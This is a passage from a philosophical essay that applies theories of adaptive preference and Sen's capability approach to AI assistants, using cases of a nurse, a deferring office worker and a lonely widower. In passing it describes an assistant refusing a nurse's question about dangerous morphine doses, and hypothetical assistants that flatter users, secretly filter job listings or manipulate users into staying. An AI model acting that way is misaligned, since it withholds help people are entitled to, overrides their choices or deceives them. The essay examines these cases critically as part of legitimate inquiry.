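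Colburn's own answer was that adaptive preferences have covert explanations. An explanation is covert if it would stop being the true explanation once the person knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason, whereas the runner can say exactly why she took up swimming and keep swimming. Colburn held that a person with a covertly caused preference has not decided for herself what is valuable, so she is to that extent less autonomous. He borrowed an example from Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and give reasons unrelated to why they want it.

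Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed this way. Some cases are easy to find in Bruckner's favour. Suppose a girl takes up the cello because, without realising it, she wants to outdo her sister, and at thirty she would rather play than do almost anything else. Nobody who learned how it began would advise her to stop. Bruckner has also defended adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell the good ones from the bad by asking how the person herself appraises them. By that test, if the fox learns how his preference was formed and would still rather hunt mice, we should leave him alone.

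This test is attractive to anyone who accepts the authority claim, because it lets the person whose life it is make the final judgment. But it has the same weakness as Arrington's test for advertising. Friedman's wife would appraise her obedience and approve of it. Reflection can expose an adapted want only if the person's standards haven't adapted too, and long deprivation tends to affect both.

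### Learning to want little

Amartya Sen, writing about poverty, argued that people who have been poor or powerless all their lives often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Anyone who measures these people's welfare by their satisfaction will conclude that they are doing fairly well. This was one of Sen's reasons for looking instead at capabilities, meaning people's real freedoms.

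Some of Sen's best-known evidence comes from a study of a rural area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published it in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Widowers often reported poor or indifferent health, while widows hardly ever did. Sen saw good reason to suspect that the widows were actually less healthy, given how little food and medical care such women usually received.

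The survey asked about health, not wants, and some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to say so. That would be silence rather than adaptation. The difference matters little for Sen's purposes, because an official who relied on the answers would have sent the doctor to the widowers in either case.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, applied the idea to the family. A wife who sees no difference between her own interest and her family's may accept a smaller share of the food without feeling she has lost anything. Her perception then affects what she gets, because people who feel entitled to little don't bargain for more.

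Sen's worry applies even without Elster's hidden mechanism. If a woman deliberately trains herself to be content without a doctor, Elster would call it character planning and raise no objection, because he was concerned with how a want came about. Sen would still worry that going by her wants alone overlooks her lack of a doctor.

Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, needed a way to decide which adaptations matter. She met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, bus service or working school and didn't think this a bad thing, since they had never known anything else. She contrasted them with a child who longs to fly like a bird and gives up the idea as he grows, which is also an adaptation, but a good one. She thought the difference lay in what people have a right to expect, so she compared preferences with a list of central human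 capabilities that includes bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledged that her list of capabilities goes against the wishes of many men and against what many women have wanted for themselves. She argued that the political goal is to give people capabilities, not to make people use them. For example, someone who fasts for religious reasons does not need rescuing, as long as she could eat if she chose to.

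Nussbaum never defined adaptive preferences exactly. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, reconstructed two possible definitions. Under the broad definition, a person has an adaptive preference whenever she fails to value a capability on Nussbaum's list. The narrow definition also requires that she formed this attitude while she had no real chance of having that capability. A girl who had a good school nearby, tried it and decided that education was worthless would have an adaptive preference only under the broad definition. Terlazzo thinks the narrow definition fits Nussbaum's later political views, but that Nussbaum kept slipping back towards the broad one when she described the listed capabilities as part of a fully human life.

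Serene Khader, who writes about development projects, objects that Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list is elitist. On Khader's own account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in circumstances that made flourishing difficult, and if she would probably give it up under better circumstances and after thinking it over. The last condition makes a claim about someone's psychology partly testable, because we can improve her circumstances first and then see whether she keeps the preference. Khader's definition still requires an account of flourishing, though, and some people will reject whichever one is used.

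### Is the concept worth keeping?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring because, he argues, we can explain whatever is wrong with a preference without mentioning that it adapted. The argument is strong for Nussbaum's villagers in Andhra Pradesh. The teacher doesn't come, and that would be just as wrong if the parents complained about it every morning. The child who gave up wanting to fly is also no worse off for having adapted.

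Dorsey's objection works against treating adaptation as a defect in the person or in her want, but less well against the claim that adaptation makes her satisfaction weaker evidence of quality. Suppose 80 percent of people would call themselves satisfied with a good assistant, and 75 percent would say the same of a poor one because they would soon get used to it. Satisfaction is then only 1.07 times as likely with a good assistant as with a poor one (80 divided by 75), so it is almost no evidence of which one a user has. This is true even if nothing is wrong with her or her contentment. The argument from user choice, however, needs her satisfaction to be strong evidence that the assistant is good.

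A more personal objection is that the concept insults the people it is applied to. Disabled people who report that their lives go well have often been told that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reply assumes what it is meant to show, that disability makes a life worse, and then uses the assumption to dismiss the people best placed to dispute it. If their unhappiness confirms the theory and their happiness is treated as a symptom of adaptation, nothing they say could count against it. Poor people can make the same objection when visiting experts discount their reports that their lives go well.

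Terlazzo makes a version of this objection against Nussbaum. She argues that a state can leave people free to live by their convictions and still wrong them by declaring their convictions about their own good false. Doing so divides citizens into those the state trusts as authorities on their own lives and those it doesn't. Terlazzo directs this objection at states, and accepts that individuals may disagree with each other's values as much as they like. An AI developer can't make laws, but a company whose assistant hundreds of millions of people talk to every week isn't much like a private individual either.

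*Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) proposes examining the options a person had, not her preference itself. Two women may want the same thing, but we would have reason to worry about the one who never had an alternative. This makes the concept much less insulting, because the criticism is directed at whoever was responsible for the options. It also suggests that a developer who suspects an adaptive preference should make the missing alternative available and then accept what users decide. The developer would not be justified in overruling them on the ground that they don't know what they want.

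### Asking for less, and deciding less

None of these philosophers was writing about AI assistants, so applying their tests to users means stretching them somewhat.

Folake is a hospice nurse, and some of her patients speak Yoruba. When she first tried an assistant, its Yoruba was clumsy, and it refused to tell her how much morphine would be dangerous for a frail patient. She stopped asking for either kind of help. A year later, she uses the assistant every day for rotas and letters, and if its developer asks whether she is satisfied, she says yes.

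Folake may only have learned what the assistant can do. In that case she still wants help with Yoruba but has stopped expecting it from this product, so her preferences haven't adapted. Or she may have come to feel that machines don't belong in conversations with the dying, a view she didn't hold before the assistant disappointed her. That would be much closer to the fox. We could find out more by watching what she does when a new version works well in Yoruba. But she has no reason to try it again, and even accurate knowledge of what an assistant can do goes out of date quickly when models improve every few months.

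A developer cannot tell from its records whether users want Yoruba less or have only stopped asking for it. In both cases requests in Yoruba fall, the developer infers that few people want to use the language, and it spends its effort on something else. Premise 2 of the argument from user choice is that choices reveal preferences, but here a fall in requests would show only that people had noticed the product's limits. Asking users about things they never request would help, but not with those whose wants really have shrunk.

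If the assistant was right to refuse, Folake's giving up on the request is like the child's giving up on flying, and nobody has a complaint. If it was wrong, because a nurse needs that information to keep patients safe, she has got used to something she should not have had to accept. Nussbaum's list helps a little, since the patients' health is at stake. But we can't tell from her contentment whether the refusal was right, because she would have got used to it either way.

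Ruth increasingly defers to her assistant. By December she asks it what to reply to her sister and whether to speak up at a meeting, and she says it is a relief not to have to decide. Elster's account fits this badly, at least at first, because she can still decide for herself. Her deferring looks more like a habit, or like the harmful addiction that Stigler and Becker described. But if her judgement gets worse for lack of use, she will no longer be able to decide well on her own, and she may then conclude that she never liked doing it.

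Nussbaum's account is more helpful here because she counts inner abilities as part of capability. A child who has never learned to read lacks the capability to read even if someone hands her a book. Similarly, if Ruth could no longer make up her mind without help, she would have lost the ability to reflect critically on how to plan her life, which is on Nussbaum's list, even if she were free to close the app at any moment. A busy surgeon who lets an assistant plan her holidays but could still plan them herself has not lost that ability.

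Under Khader's test, Ruth would spend a few weeks making her own decisions, with a frank friend to talk to, and then see whether she wanted the old arrangement back. Under Bruckner's, she would think about her deference and say whether she approves of it. Bruckner's test is easier to carry out but less reliable in her case, since she might well ask the assistant what to say.

### Company that people did not choose

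Martin is a retired surveyor whose wife died three years ago and whose two closest friends have moved abroad. He started using an assistant for crossword clues and now talks to it most evenings. He says he prefers it to people, who tire him. His preference appeared after his options had narrowed, which makes it look like the fox's. But he might also have found the AI better company than he expected, in which case his preference is more like that of Hayek's reader discovering novels.

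Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran the experiments that bear most directly on cases like his. They recruited 1,951 people for three studies. In each, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, rated how it would be to share it with an AI and with a human stranger, and said which they would choose. The first study, a survey of 250 people, ended there. In the other two, the researchers assigned participants a partner largely at random, regardless of their choice, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions to be supportive as the AI. After exclusions, the results on assigned partners come from 944 people.

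Most people chose the AI: 76 percent in the first study, 70 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. On average, people expected more emotional support from a human. Even those who chose the AI expected slightly more from a human, so they didn't choose it because they thought it would be kinder. Most of them expected a human to judge them, while people who chose a human expected no difference in how much the two would judge them.

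Whether people got the partner they had asked for mattered only if the partner was an AI. Those who chose an AI and got one were about 1.2 points more satisfied, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who chose an AI and got a human. They also felt more empathy and enjoyed the conversation more. Those who chose a human and got an AI were a little more satisfied than people with human partners, but found their partner no more empathetic and the conversation no more enjoyable. The quality of the AI's messages doesn't explain why people who had chosen it responded better, because another model graded its replies to both groups as equally empathetic.

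Even so, the conversation affected what people wanted next. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human. The difference held both among people who had originally chosen an AI and among those who had chosen a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one next time. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences steer later choices.

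That is true compared with talking to a human, but the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that most of the gap comes from people who had wanted an AI, talked to a stranger instead, and changed their minds. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 68 percent had already wanted one, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Of the 415 who talked to a human, 62 percent had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. At least 69 of the 258 people who had wanted an AI but talked to a human must have switched, even if everyone who had wanted a human still did. The comparison is rough because the later question was about a future experience and described the human as a stranger, and because no group went without a conversation.

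### A month of conversations

Five minutes with a stranger is very different from Martin's evenings. The fourth study, part of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial that also measured emotional dependence, followed 981 people for 28 days. They talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for venting or talking about personal issues.

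| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The personal group's preferences shifted most, and the non-personal group's hardly changed. But people in the open-ended group, who could talk about anything, also became more willing to choose an AI, by 9.5 points, although a model classed fewer than a tenth of their conversations as emotional support. This does not fit Shi and colleagues' summary that the shift happened only when conversations turned personal. Perhaps a small amount of personal conversation is enough to cause the shift, or perhaps people come to trust a generally useful AI when they choose the subject themselves. The open-ended group's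 drop in choosing humans was not reliably larger than the non-personal group's.

The researchers also counted 13 kinds of behaviour in the chats. People whose AI more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to prefer an AI at the end and less likely to choose a human, even after adjusting for their initial preference. This part of the study was observational. Someone who was warming to the AI would probably confide in it more and so receive more sympathy, which would produce the same pattern.

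There are other reasons for caution. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, and people who disliked talking to a chatbot every day may have been the most likely to drop out. The study recorded what people said they would prefer but did not track whom they turned to. At the end, nearly three-quarters of the personal group said they would still choose a human.

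### Adaptation or learning?

There is a good case that these people were learning. In the short studies, those who talked to an AI raised their estimate of its emotional support by about a point on a 7-point scale. People who had wanted a human ended up thinking as highly of AI support as its supporters had at the start. Those who talked to a human found strangers much less judgemental than they had feared (by 1.2 points), and many of them then moved towards humans. We would expect this if people were correcting their beliefs about whichever partner they tried. The change is also hard to describe as sour grapes, because the people who had wanted an AI and didn't get one seem, if anything, to have had a good reason for wanting it less.

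Colburn notes that, on Elster's account, people who adapt their preferences tend to think less of the options they can't have, whereas character planners tend to think more of the ones they can. A sign of Elster's kind of adaptation would be that people who wanted a human and were given an AI came to think less of human listeners. Shi and colleagues can't tell whether this happened, because after the conversation they asked people to rate only the partner they had talked to.

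The month-long study gives a hint in the other direction. People in the personal group became about 10 points less likely to choose a human, though chatting with an AI had taught them nothing new about their friends. Perhaps humans seemed worse by comparison, which would still be a form of learning. Or a month of easy sympathy may have made confiding in someone feel like more effort than before. The second explanation is closer to what worries people about Martin, but it is not Elster's adaptation either, since nobody had taken these people's friends away.

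Even if people were learning, they were learning how a conversation feels while it lasts. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm companion produced no measurable benefit to people's emotional health, so someone can be right that AI support is more comforting than she expected and still not know whether it is doing her any good.

We can't draw conclusions about Martin from either the short studies or the long one, because the researchers did not start with people who had nobody to talk to. Khader's experiment would be more useful for his case: researchers would give some lonely people who have come to prefer an AI a regular human listener for a few months, leave the AI available, and ask again which they prefer. The people who asked for an AI and got a stranger went through a five-minute version of this, and more than a quarter of them changed their minds. This suggests that fear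 of judgement accounted for a good part of their preference. The fear was a mistaken belief rather than a reduced desire for human company, but it kept people away from that company just as effectively.

The distinction may also become harder to draw over time. Suppose Martin learned, correctly, that the AI was sometimes better company than his old friends abroad. If he rings them less, they will ring him less, and in two years he may have nobody to ring. He might still say that he prefers the AI to people, but it would be much harder to know whether he had discovered this preference or adapted to having nobody left to ring.

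## Sen's objections: choice, welfare and capability

Even if we knew that Martin's preference for the AI was entirely his own, shaped by neither the product nor the loss of his friends, we couldn't conclude that his evenings with it are good for him. Sen's doubts about relying on people's choices apply however their preferences were formed. He argued that people often choose for reasons other than their own benefit, that what they choose depends on what else is on offer, and that someone who gets what she prefers may still lack the freedom to live well.

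### One ranking with too many jobs

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what ought to be done, and describe what she actually chose. Economists called her rational if her choices never contradicted one another. But Sen wrote that she must be "a bit of a fool" if she had no use for the distinctions between these four ideas.

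Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that the argument depends on separating three motives. People act from narrow self-interest when they pursue their own welfare and it depends only on the goods they enjoy. They act from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect their own welfare, as when helping someone makes them feel better. Commitment can lead a person to choose something she expects to leave her worse off than another option would. In Sen's illustration, your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you ill, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

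Folake could choose the same assistant for any of three reasons. It might write the best rotas. Her father might share the subscription, and it might pain her to watch him struggle with the alternatives. Or she might choose it because its developer doesn't store patients' details, even though a rival would save her an hour every evening. The developer records one subscription in each case, but in the last case the rival would have made her own life easier.

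Economists can partly accommodate sympathy by counting Folake's father's comfort among the things that make her happy. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic, though Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy doesn't fit easily into orthodox theory. Commitment is harder to accommodate because it breaks the link between what a person chooses and what benefits her.

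To make room for commitment, *Rational Fools* proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. Ruth might rank one assistant higher for being pleasant and the other higher for helping her think. She might wish she acted on the second ranking more often. That wish is a meta-preference, and it doesn't show in her subscription if she keeps choosing by pleasantness.

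Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, sided with Sen against revealed preference theory but would keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that determine it. On this view, Folake simply prefers the more private assistant, and her patients' privacy is one of her reasons. This account is simpler, and it leaves Sen's objection mostly intact. If a preference can reflect duty, loyalty and habit as well as personal advantage, satisfying it may not benefit the person who has it.

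That is a problem for the welfare reading of premise 4 but not for the authority reading. If anything, commitment favours the authority reading, since someone who gives up her own comfort for a principle has a strong claim that others should respect her decision. But Folake's decision was about privacy, not the assistant's habit of agreeing with her, so the developer can't cite her subscription as approval of that habit.

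In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) apply Sen's criticism to AI. They point out that if someone puts her career before her relationships, her behaviour looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others, so a system that learns only from behaviour can't tell the difference. Economists have tried to repair the theory by setting aside choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that such repairs rely on outside judgements, because nobody can work out from a list of preferences what counts as addiction or as enough information. They would rather build models of people's values that include the reasons for holding them, though they concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

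Asking people what they want can reveal less about their preferences than observing their choices. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent given people's past choices correctly predicted 74 percent of their later ones, while an agent given their written instructions predicted 71 percent. About half of the participants communicated their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better in writing, and the rest did equally well either way. Choices worked better largely because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words.

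This is good evidence that past choices help to predict future ones. It doesn't bear on Sen's objection, because the experiment counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose next. If Folake chose the slower, more private assistant every time, an agent could predict her choices perfectly without any information about what she gave up by making them.

### The last apple

Economists who gave up the link between choice and welfare could still hold that a rational person's choices must be consistent with one another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called this idea essentially confused.

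One of the conditions he had in mind sounds almost undeniable. If a person picks something from a large set of options, she should also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. The fastest runner in a country must, after all, be the fastest runner in her own town. Economists call this condition α, or Chernoff's condition. If C(A) stands for what she chooses from set A, and A is part of a larger set B, the condition is

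if x is in C(B) and x is in A, then x is in C(A)

*Social Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) quotes Sen's counterexample in full. A guest at a dinner table receives the fruit basket with one apple left in it. She would like the apple but decides to behave decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

| What is in the basket | Her options | What she chooses |
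|---|---|---|
| One apple | Nothing, apple y | Nothing |
| Two apples | Nothing, apple y, apple z | Apple y |

She takes apple y from the larger set. Apple y is also in the smaller set, so the condition requires her to take it there too, and she doesn't. Yet her choices are reasonable, because she likes apples and won't take the last one. The same choices would be baffling if she were alone in her kitchen. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

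The obvious reply is that the guest faces different options in the two cases, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Bossert and Suzumura made a reply of this kind precise. They list the choices that a social norm forbids and require only that a person choose the best of what remains. Here the norm forbids taking apple y when the only alternative is nothing. The guest therefore has one permitted option in the first case and all three in the second, so a single ranking that puts y above nothing fits both choices.

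Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, gave a more general reformulation and argued that none of these repairs weakens Sen's main point. An economist has to know that the guest is being polite before deciding which choices to exempt. Otherwise, he could describe every option differently on every occasion, and no choices would count as inconsistent.

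### What a menu tells the chooser

The visitor who hurries home when his host offers tea or cocaine violates the same condition, but he does so because he learns something from the extra option, not because he follows a rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an older example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a restaurant customer orders fish when offered only fish and steak, then switches to steak when the waiter remembers that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. He thinks that only good restaurants serve such things, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak properly.

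Anyone trying to learn from choices needs to treat these two kinds of case differently. The restaurant customer cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. If he had known the quality from the start, the snails would not have changed his choice. The dinner guest already knows everything about the apple. She leaves it because of what else is in the basket, so more information would not change her choice.

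Both kinds of case could arise with AI assistants. Ruth's case resembles the restaurant example because the arrival of a third, even more flattering assistant led her to discover that she had been enjoying the praise. A developer could have given her the same information by telling her how often each assistant agrees with its users. For the other kind, suppose Folake's hospice has bought a few licences for a premium assistant. She takes one when two are free, but when only one is left she uses the basic version in case a doctor needs the licence more. The developer's records then show her choosing the basic version when the premium one was available, and no product description would have changed her mind.

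In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added that the act of choosing can itself matter. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he wouldn't rush to grab it. Similarly, Ruth could enjoy unprompted praise but be embarrassed to turn on a setting called "tell me I'm right". If hardly anyone used such a setting, the developer wouldn't know whether its users disliked praise or only disliked asking for it.

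The formula that turns raters' verdicts into scores cannot represent effects like these, because it gives each answer a single score regardless of the alternative shown with it. Suppose raters prefer warm praise to mild praise 73 percent of the time, and mild praise to a plain warning 73 percent of the time. Each result corresponds to a one-point lead in score, so warm praise should lead the warning by two points and win about 88 percent of the time. But a rater who reads the praise next to a warning about Ruth's savings may notice what the praise leaves out and choose the warning. No set of scores can then fit all three results, and the trained assistant's behavior will depend partly on which pairs the developer happened to show raters.

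Even if users' rankings never varied with the menu, their choices among a few assistants would reveal very little about what they prefer. Suppose assistants could differ in only ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether they volunteer bad news. There would be 1,024 possible assistants and 523,776 pairs to compare. If only four were on the market, a user's choice would show at most that she prefers one to the other three, not which of its traits she chose it for. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment (2020)* also questions why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system ought to do, since satisfying them is at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy.

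### What people are able to do and be

If neither choice nor satisfaction shows how well a life is going, we need another way to judge it. From 1979 onwards, Sen developed an approach based on capabilities, which are people's freedoms to achieve functionings. Functionings are things a person does or is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, meaning the different lives she could lead.

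The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains the idea with a bicycle. A bicycle helps most people get about, but not someone without legs. She might own one and delight in it but still lack transport, so we can't judge what she can do from what she owns or how she feels about it. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factors" for the conditions, such as health, where someone lives and local customs, that determine whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning.

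People also differ in how well they can convert an AI assistant's help into something of value to them. A solicitor and a tenant facing eviction might pay for the same subscription and get the same draft letter. If the assistant got a clause wrong, the solicitor will spot it, but the tenant may send the letter as it stands and lose his flat.

A formal freedom is a real one only if a person has the means to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but no means of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Premise 1 of the argument from user choice already required that users can tell the assistants apart and switch easily. In Sen's sense, choosing freely also requires the time to compare them and an alternative if none of them is any good.

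Sen also argued that the options people don't take can matter. A starving man and Nussbaum's religious faster may be equally undernourished, but only the faster can choose to eat. Suppose Martin's neighbour Jean also talks to an assistant most evenings, but has a daughter in the next street and a standing invitation to the pub quiz. They could have identical usage records and report the same satisfaction, even though Jean could spend those evenings with other people and Martin may not have that option.

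More options don't always mean more freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. Similarly, a tenth assistant that differs from the other nine only in name adds little freedom. Sen also argued that eradicating malaria from an area increases its inhabitants' freedom, although it gives them no additional options. By the same reasoning, a developer might make its users freer by removing a manipulative feature. The comparison with malaria, which nobody wants, is weaker when the feature is something many people enjoy, such as encouragement.

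### Well-being, agency and process

Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all her aims, including those that do her no good. He also distinguished what she achieves from what she is free to achieve. Suppose Ruth learns that the hospital underpays its cleaners and wants to correct this before she leaves.

| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
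| Well-being | She sleeps better after resigning | She could stay or go without falling into debt |
| Agency | The cleaners get their back pay | She could raise the matter with a real chance of success |

Raising the matter could lose her sleep, a good reference and several friends in the office. An assistant designed to protect her well-being might talk her out of it, and she might be happier as a result. In Sen's terms, the assistant would have served her well-being at the expense of her agency. This problem applies to critics of user choice as well as to its defenders, since a developer that replaced users' choices with a measure of their well-being could still fail to respect what they care about.

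Freedom also has an opportunity aspect, which is what a person is able to achieve, and a process aspect, which is whether she decides without interference. Capability belongs to the opportunity aspect. If an assistant secretly hides 40 job advertisements from Ruth and shows her only the one she would have picked anyway, she gets the job she would have chosen, but the assistant has made the choice. A person can also be free from interference and have nothing worth choosing. So neither capability nor the absence of manipulation can be all we want from an assistant.

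### What an assistant might widen or narrow

Sen developed these ideas largely with poverty and development in mind, so applying them to AI assistants takes some interpretation. The clearest gain is access to expertise. Folake can ask at three in the morning why two drugs interact, and the tenant can find out that his landlord must give him written notice. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites studies by Noy and Zhang on professional writing and by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer support, in which generative AI most helped people with the least skill or experience. Ruan calls these real gains in capability but notes that the studies cover limited tasks over short periods and can't show whether people lose skills in the long run.

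A capability that a person has only with an assistant's help still seems to belong to her rather than to the assistant, just as a woman who needs glasses can still read. It matters more who can take that help away. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Alexander argues that being able to do something is not enough if a person can do it only through the goodwill of others. Folake's access to medical explanations depends on a company that can raise the price, change the model or start refusing her questions next week.

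If Ruth's judgement weakens from lack of use, she also becomes worse at deciding when to rely on the assistant. An assistant could also strengthen her judgement, for example by asking for her view before giving its own, or by making the best case against her plans. Ruth stopped using the frank assistant, which did some of this.

Assistants could also affect people's ability to revise their aims. A girl in a strict religious community might ask an assistant about ways of life that nobody around her will discuss. But Ruan warns that an AI system acting on someone's stated objective may gradually reduce their ability to change it. If Ruth once said she wanted to be a finance director, an assistant that remembers this might keep finding courses, contacts and vacancies for her, and the idea of doing something else might never come up.

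Human ties may be the hardest capability to assess by looking at individual users. An assistant can help an immigrant write to his neighbours in their own language, or let Ruth rehearse a difficult talk with her sister. But friendship depends on other people, so if enough of them take their troubles to an assistant, even those who never use one will find fewer friends in the habit of confiding and listening. Each user might be choosing sensibly for herself, and no user's choice would reveal the loss. The month-long experiments, in which people grew less inclined to turn to others, suggest that such a loss is possible, though they measured only attitudes.

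The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether "capability" should cover only valuable abilities or also harmful ones, such as the ability to pollute or to be violent at home. An assistant that shows a man how to read his wife's messages expands his capabilities in the broader sense and reduces hers. So expanding capabilities can't be the goal without some view about which ones are worth expanding, and for whom.

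### When AI helps to form the preference

Ruan's paper extends Sen's objections to AI systems that help form the preferences they satisfy. The paper is about economies with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do much of the economically valuable thinking people now do), but its argument about preferences doesn't depend on AI reaching that point. Ruan argues that economists had reason to use choices as evidence of welfare, because this spared them from judging how people live. But that restraint relies on assumptions that become fragile when a system can learn which emotional states keep a person engaged, tailor its persuasion to that person, or make leaving painful.

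One of Ruan's seven propositions is that if an AI system can alter how noticeable, strong or achievable a person's preferences seem, or how she ranks them, then her purchases and engagement don't independently show that she is better off. The more influence the system has, the more other evidence we need. Ruan asks for disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the system's influence, people's endorsement on reflection, and separate measures of well-being. Including how achievable a preference seems is useful because it extends the proposition to Elster's fox as well as Galbraith's advertisers. An assistant that keeps telling Martin how hard it is to make friends at his age could make him want less without selling him anything.

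Ruan then proposes Flourishing Value Theory, which measures a system's value by the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. The measure takes account of who gains and who loses, and of social and environmental limits. Prices and profits remain partial signals. Ruan also sets floors, which are limits that a system must not breach whatever its benefits. The agency floor includes freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave, and the right to appeal to a human being. An assistant that manipulated Ruth into staying would fail this standard, however many well-written cover letters it produced.

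Ruan also holds that we should evaluate an AI together with the institution that runs it. The same model's value could depend on whether a company earns money from the hours people spend using it or a public library offers it free. That seems right, and premise 4 overlooks it by treating an assistant's values as something users approve or reject apart from the institution.

Ruan's proposal is still a framework, with its formalisation and calibration left for later, and nobody has yet used it to score an assistant. One of its safeguards, endorsement on reflection, fails if the assistant has shaped the reflection, which was also the problem with Arrington's test. Another, the use of separate measures of well-being, is harder for an assistant to influence, at least if the measures include health, income or friendships as well as people's reports of how they feel. But choosing those measures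 means deciding what a good life contains, and a defender of consumer sovereignty will ask who gets to decide.

### Who picks the capabilities?

Rawls feared that the capability approach would favour one view of the good life. He thought a just society should give people a fair share of general-purpose resources, such as income and rights, and leave them to pursue their own ideas of the good. Sen replied that equal resources don't give people equal freedom, because people differ greatly in what they can do with them. This reply is convincing. A developer that offers the solicitor and the tenant the same assistant at the same price is not treating them equally in the way that matters to them, which is what each can do with it. But Rawls could accept this and still object to anyone else deciding which freedoms matter. The economist Robert Sugden has criticised Sen's approach on similar grounds.

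Nussbaum's point that people can leave a capability unused only partly answers the worry about paternalism. An assistant that asks Ruth for her own opinion before every answer maintains her ability to judge, but makes her do something she may find tiresome. The developer could let her switch the question off to avoid overruling her, but she may then lose that ability.

Capabilities are also difficult to measure, because a capability set includes lives that a person could lead but doesn't. The best-known index based on the approach, the United Nations' Human Development Index, covers only life expectancy, schooling and income. Sen disliked its crudeness but came to accept it because it could compete with gross domestic product for public attention. He also argued that rough information about the right thing can be more useful than precise information about the wrong one. With AI assistants,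 finding out more about users could do harm. To know whether Martin is more like the faster or the starving man, a developer would have to know whom he could ring and whether they would answer. The conversations may contain much of this information, but many people would rather a company did not look for it.

Nussbaum answers the question of who decides with a list of central capabilities, which she wants every constitution to guarantee up to a threshold. Sen refused to draw up such a list because he thought it would treat the values people may come to hold as irrelevant. He thought these decisions could legitimately come only from the people concerned, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. The development researcher Sabina Alkire found some support for asking them. When she had people in Pakistan discuss what local projects had done for them, even the very poor valued things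 other than material well-being, such as religion and taking part in social life.

Public reasoning will rarely produce a complete ranking, but Sen showed that people can disagree about a great deal and still reach some conclusions. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. They all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. But if they must choose between three units of literacy and one of health, the first person favours literacy (1.5 to 1) and the fourth favours health (1 to 0.6), so the group has no shared answer.

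A public discussion about AI assistants would probably go the same way. Most people might agree that an assistant should not make lonely users lonelier to keep them talking, but disagree about how much convenience users should give up to keep exercising their own judgement. There would be a good case for letting users choose on the second issue, since Sen's method does not settle it.

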